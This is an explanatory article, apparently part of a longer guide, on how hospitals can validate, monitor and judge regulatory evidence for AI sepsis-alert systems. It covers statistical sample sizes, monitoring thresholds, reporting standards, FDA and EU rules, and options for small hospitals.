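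Checking subgroups takes even more cases. If a quarter of the 200 patients with sepsis are over 80 and the program finds 40 of those 50, the confidence interval for that group runs from 66% to 90%. Vendors' claims about subgroups call for the same caution. The Bayesian clearance reports no statistically significant differences in performance by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but the study included only 233 septic stays. A group that accounted for a tenth of those stays would have had about 23, so a large difference could have gone unnoticed.

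### Introducing the system with a comparison group

A silent run can't show whether staff will act on the alerts or whether patients will benefit. A hospital can test both by switching the system on in a few wards at a time, in random order, and comparing wards that have it with wards that don't yet. This avoids the main weakness of the before-and-after study in Beijing, which had no control group.

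Few hospitals can detect a change in deaths this way. If 20% of patients with sepsis die and the alert reduces that to 16%, a trial needs about 1,450 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomises wards instead of patients. The hospital in the example would need at least four years, but within months it could measure how quickly patients receive antibiotics and how many receive them unnecessarily. A faster first dose is weaker evidence that the alert helps than fewer deaths would be, but if treatment is no faster with the alert, the hospital has little reason to keep it.

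### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

Hospitals have no standard monitoring scheme to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, describes research on systems after development as using varied methods and unclear concepts. A hospital can still use the results of its silent run to set its own monitoring limits.

If the example hospital chooses the 5% threshold, it should expect about 300 alerts in 30 days, 48 of them true. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 19, which is three standard deviations. The hospital should investigate if it gets fewer than 29 true alerts in a month, a PPV below 10%. Staff should first check whether early treatment prevented some of the expected cases. They should also count missed cases.

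If the laboratory feed fails or the number of alerts doubles overnight, the hospital should stop using the system at once rather than wait a month for diagnoses. It should name someone who can switch the system off that day and decide in advance how staff will look for sepsis without it. After a major software update, it should repeat at least a short silent run.

The hospital should write these limits down before the system goes live, because people will find reasons to keep using it once the hospital has paid for the system and trained its staff.

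### What the reporting standards cover

Four recent standards can help a hospital judge the studies a vendor sends it:

| Standard | Year | Purpose | Stage of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Reporting | Early, small-scale use in live care |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Reporting | Development and validation of prediction models |
| PROBAST+AI | 2025 | Judging risk of bias and relevance to the intended patients | Development and validation of prediction models |
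| STARD-AI | 2025 | Reporting | Diagnostic accuracy against a reference standard |

TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI overlap, but TRIPOD+AI is for models that estimate current or future risk, while STARD-AI is for tests that classify patients as having a condition or not. DECIDE-AI covers matters the other standards largely leave out. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on software that writes clinical notes, describes DECIDE-AI as designed for systems that change during deployment, form part of clinicians' work and need safety monitoring.

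The evidence that such standards improve studies is thin. Böhnke and colleagues found no apparent benefit from journals' reporting policies in studies of decision support, although their search ended in 2021, before any of these four standards existed. PROBAST+AI has helped reviewers find faults in models that predict death from sepsis, but finding faults in finished studies doesn't prevent them in new ones. A checklist's existence isn't evidence that it works either, and the review *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* included tools whether or not anyone had formally evaluated them.

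The standards are most useful to a hospital as a list of questions. If a vendor's study doesn't report how many patients the researchers excluded, the hospital can ask.

### US rules

In the United States, the evidence a vendor needs depends on whether its software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision support escapes if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
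2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
3. It gives a clinician recommendations without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation independently.

FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its January 2026 guidance. The 2022 version was criticized for adding conditions that the law arguably did not contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules on software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency no longer considers whether a decision is time-critical under the third criterion, but still does under the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision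 Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials.

FDA does not review the accuracy of exempt software before sale. It recommends that vendors describe their data and validation results in plain language, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own. A product can lose its exemption if the vendor discloses too little. In one of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. FDA considers it a device, and therefore not exempt, because the vendor doesn't adequately disclose the program's inputs, the details of its test data or the main reasons for its advice.

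FDA's 2024 order set stricter rules for sepsis software. Before selling a product, the company must test it on representative patients whose data it did not use for training. It must report results by hospital and demographic group, examine the effect of missing inputs and show that clinicians can use the product correctly. After sale, it must monitor accuracy in real use, look for the causes of any change and have a procedure for telling users how well the product currently performs. The order does not require evidence that the product improves patient outcomes.

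The Bayesian device is a good test of how strict these rules are in practice. Its company studied 7,732 stays at four hospitals:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis that it flagged | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2% to 84.6% |
| Other stays that it left unflagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8% to 90.2% |
| Individual flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0% to 13.2% |

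The company's preset target was for the lower ends of the first two intervals to exceed 80%, and the device missed it for sensitivity. FDA still cleared the device, based on its overall performance, as substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore, although ImmunoScore is for patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The test also counted a flag as correct if it came as late as 24 hours after sepsis began. Clearance therefore gives a hospital useful figures from a documented test, but it doesn't show that the device warns doctors early.

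MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that many sepsis tools have run as general decision support, without FDA review. FDA guidance now identifies sepsis alarms as devices, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the alarm it already uses has clearance.

Rules for AI devices in general are still incomplete. FDA published draft guidance on testing and maintaining them in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include the final version and a first draft of guidance on generative AI, the category that includes large language models. In August, FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

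### EU rules

The EU regulates clinical decision support mainly through the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Before software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment can be sold, an independent body usually has to check it. The manufacturer must present a clinical evaluation of the product's performance and safety, and keep collecting evidence after sale. The regulation sets no single minimum sensitivity, because the evidence has to fit the product's stated purpose. Software that only stores or transmits records falls outside these rules, and a hospital that builds a system for its own use can avoid many of them under certain conditions.

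The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to state the accuracy of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, in their instructions and to monitor the systems after sale. These duties were due to start in August 2027 for medical devices, but the EU has postponed them. A European Parliament summary gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared on 24 July.

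Medical devices did not get the exemption that machinery received, so the AI Act and medical device law will probably both apply to them, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* predicted when negotiators reached agreement. The European Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law already has similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

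The device rules may change too. The Commission proposed a reform in December 2025 that was still under debate in September 2026. It would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). It would also relax the classification of some devices and end fixed five-year recertification, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

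### Small hospitals

These checks may be impractical for small hospitals. A hospital with five admissions a day and a sepsis rate of 4% would need almost three years to collect 200 sepsis cases. It may also have no statistician and no doctors with time to review records.

One proposed answer is a shared testing service. Ten such hospitals could collect 200 cases in about 100 days and pay for one team of reviewers. But each would contribute only about 20 cases, so the pooled result could hide the system's failures at one hospital. A central laboratory that tests software on stored records also cannot detect that a particular hospital's blood results arrive two hours late.

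Another option is to make vendors disclose more. Hospitals could require the information on FDA's recommended list as a condition of purchase and ask for results from places of similar size. But disclosure helps only if the evidence exists. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers programs that read eye images, found that LumineticsCore had published evidence from after it went on sale, but found none for EyeArt, which researchers had validated in several countries.

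Even a small hospital can check how many of its own patients the system flags, because this doesn't require knowing their diagnoses. If the vendor's documents imply that the system will flag 20% of patients, it should flag about 30 of the 150 patients such a hospital might admit in a month. If it flags 75, the threshold or the data feed is probably wrong for that hospital. Staff can do this check before nurses start receiving alerts.
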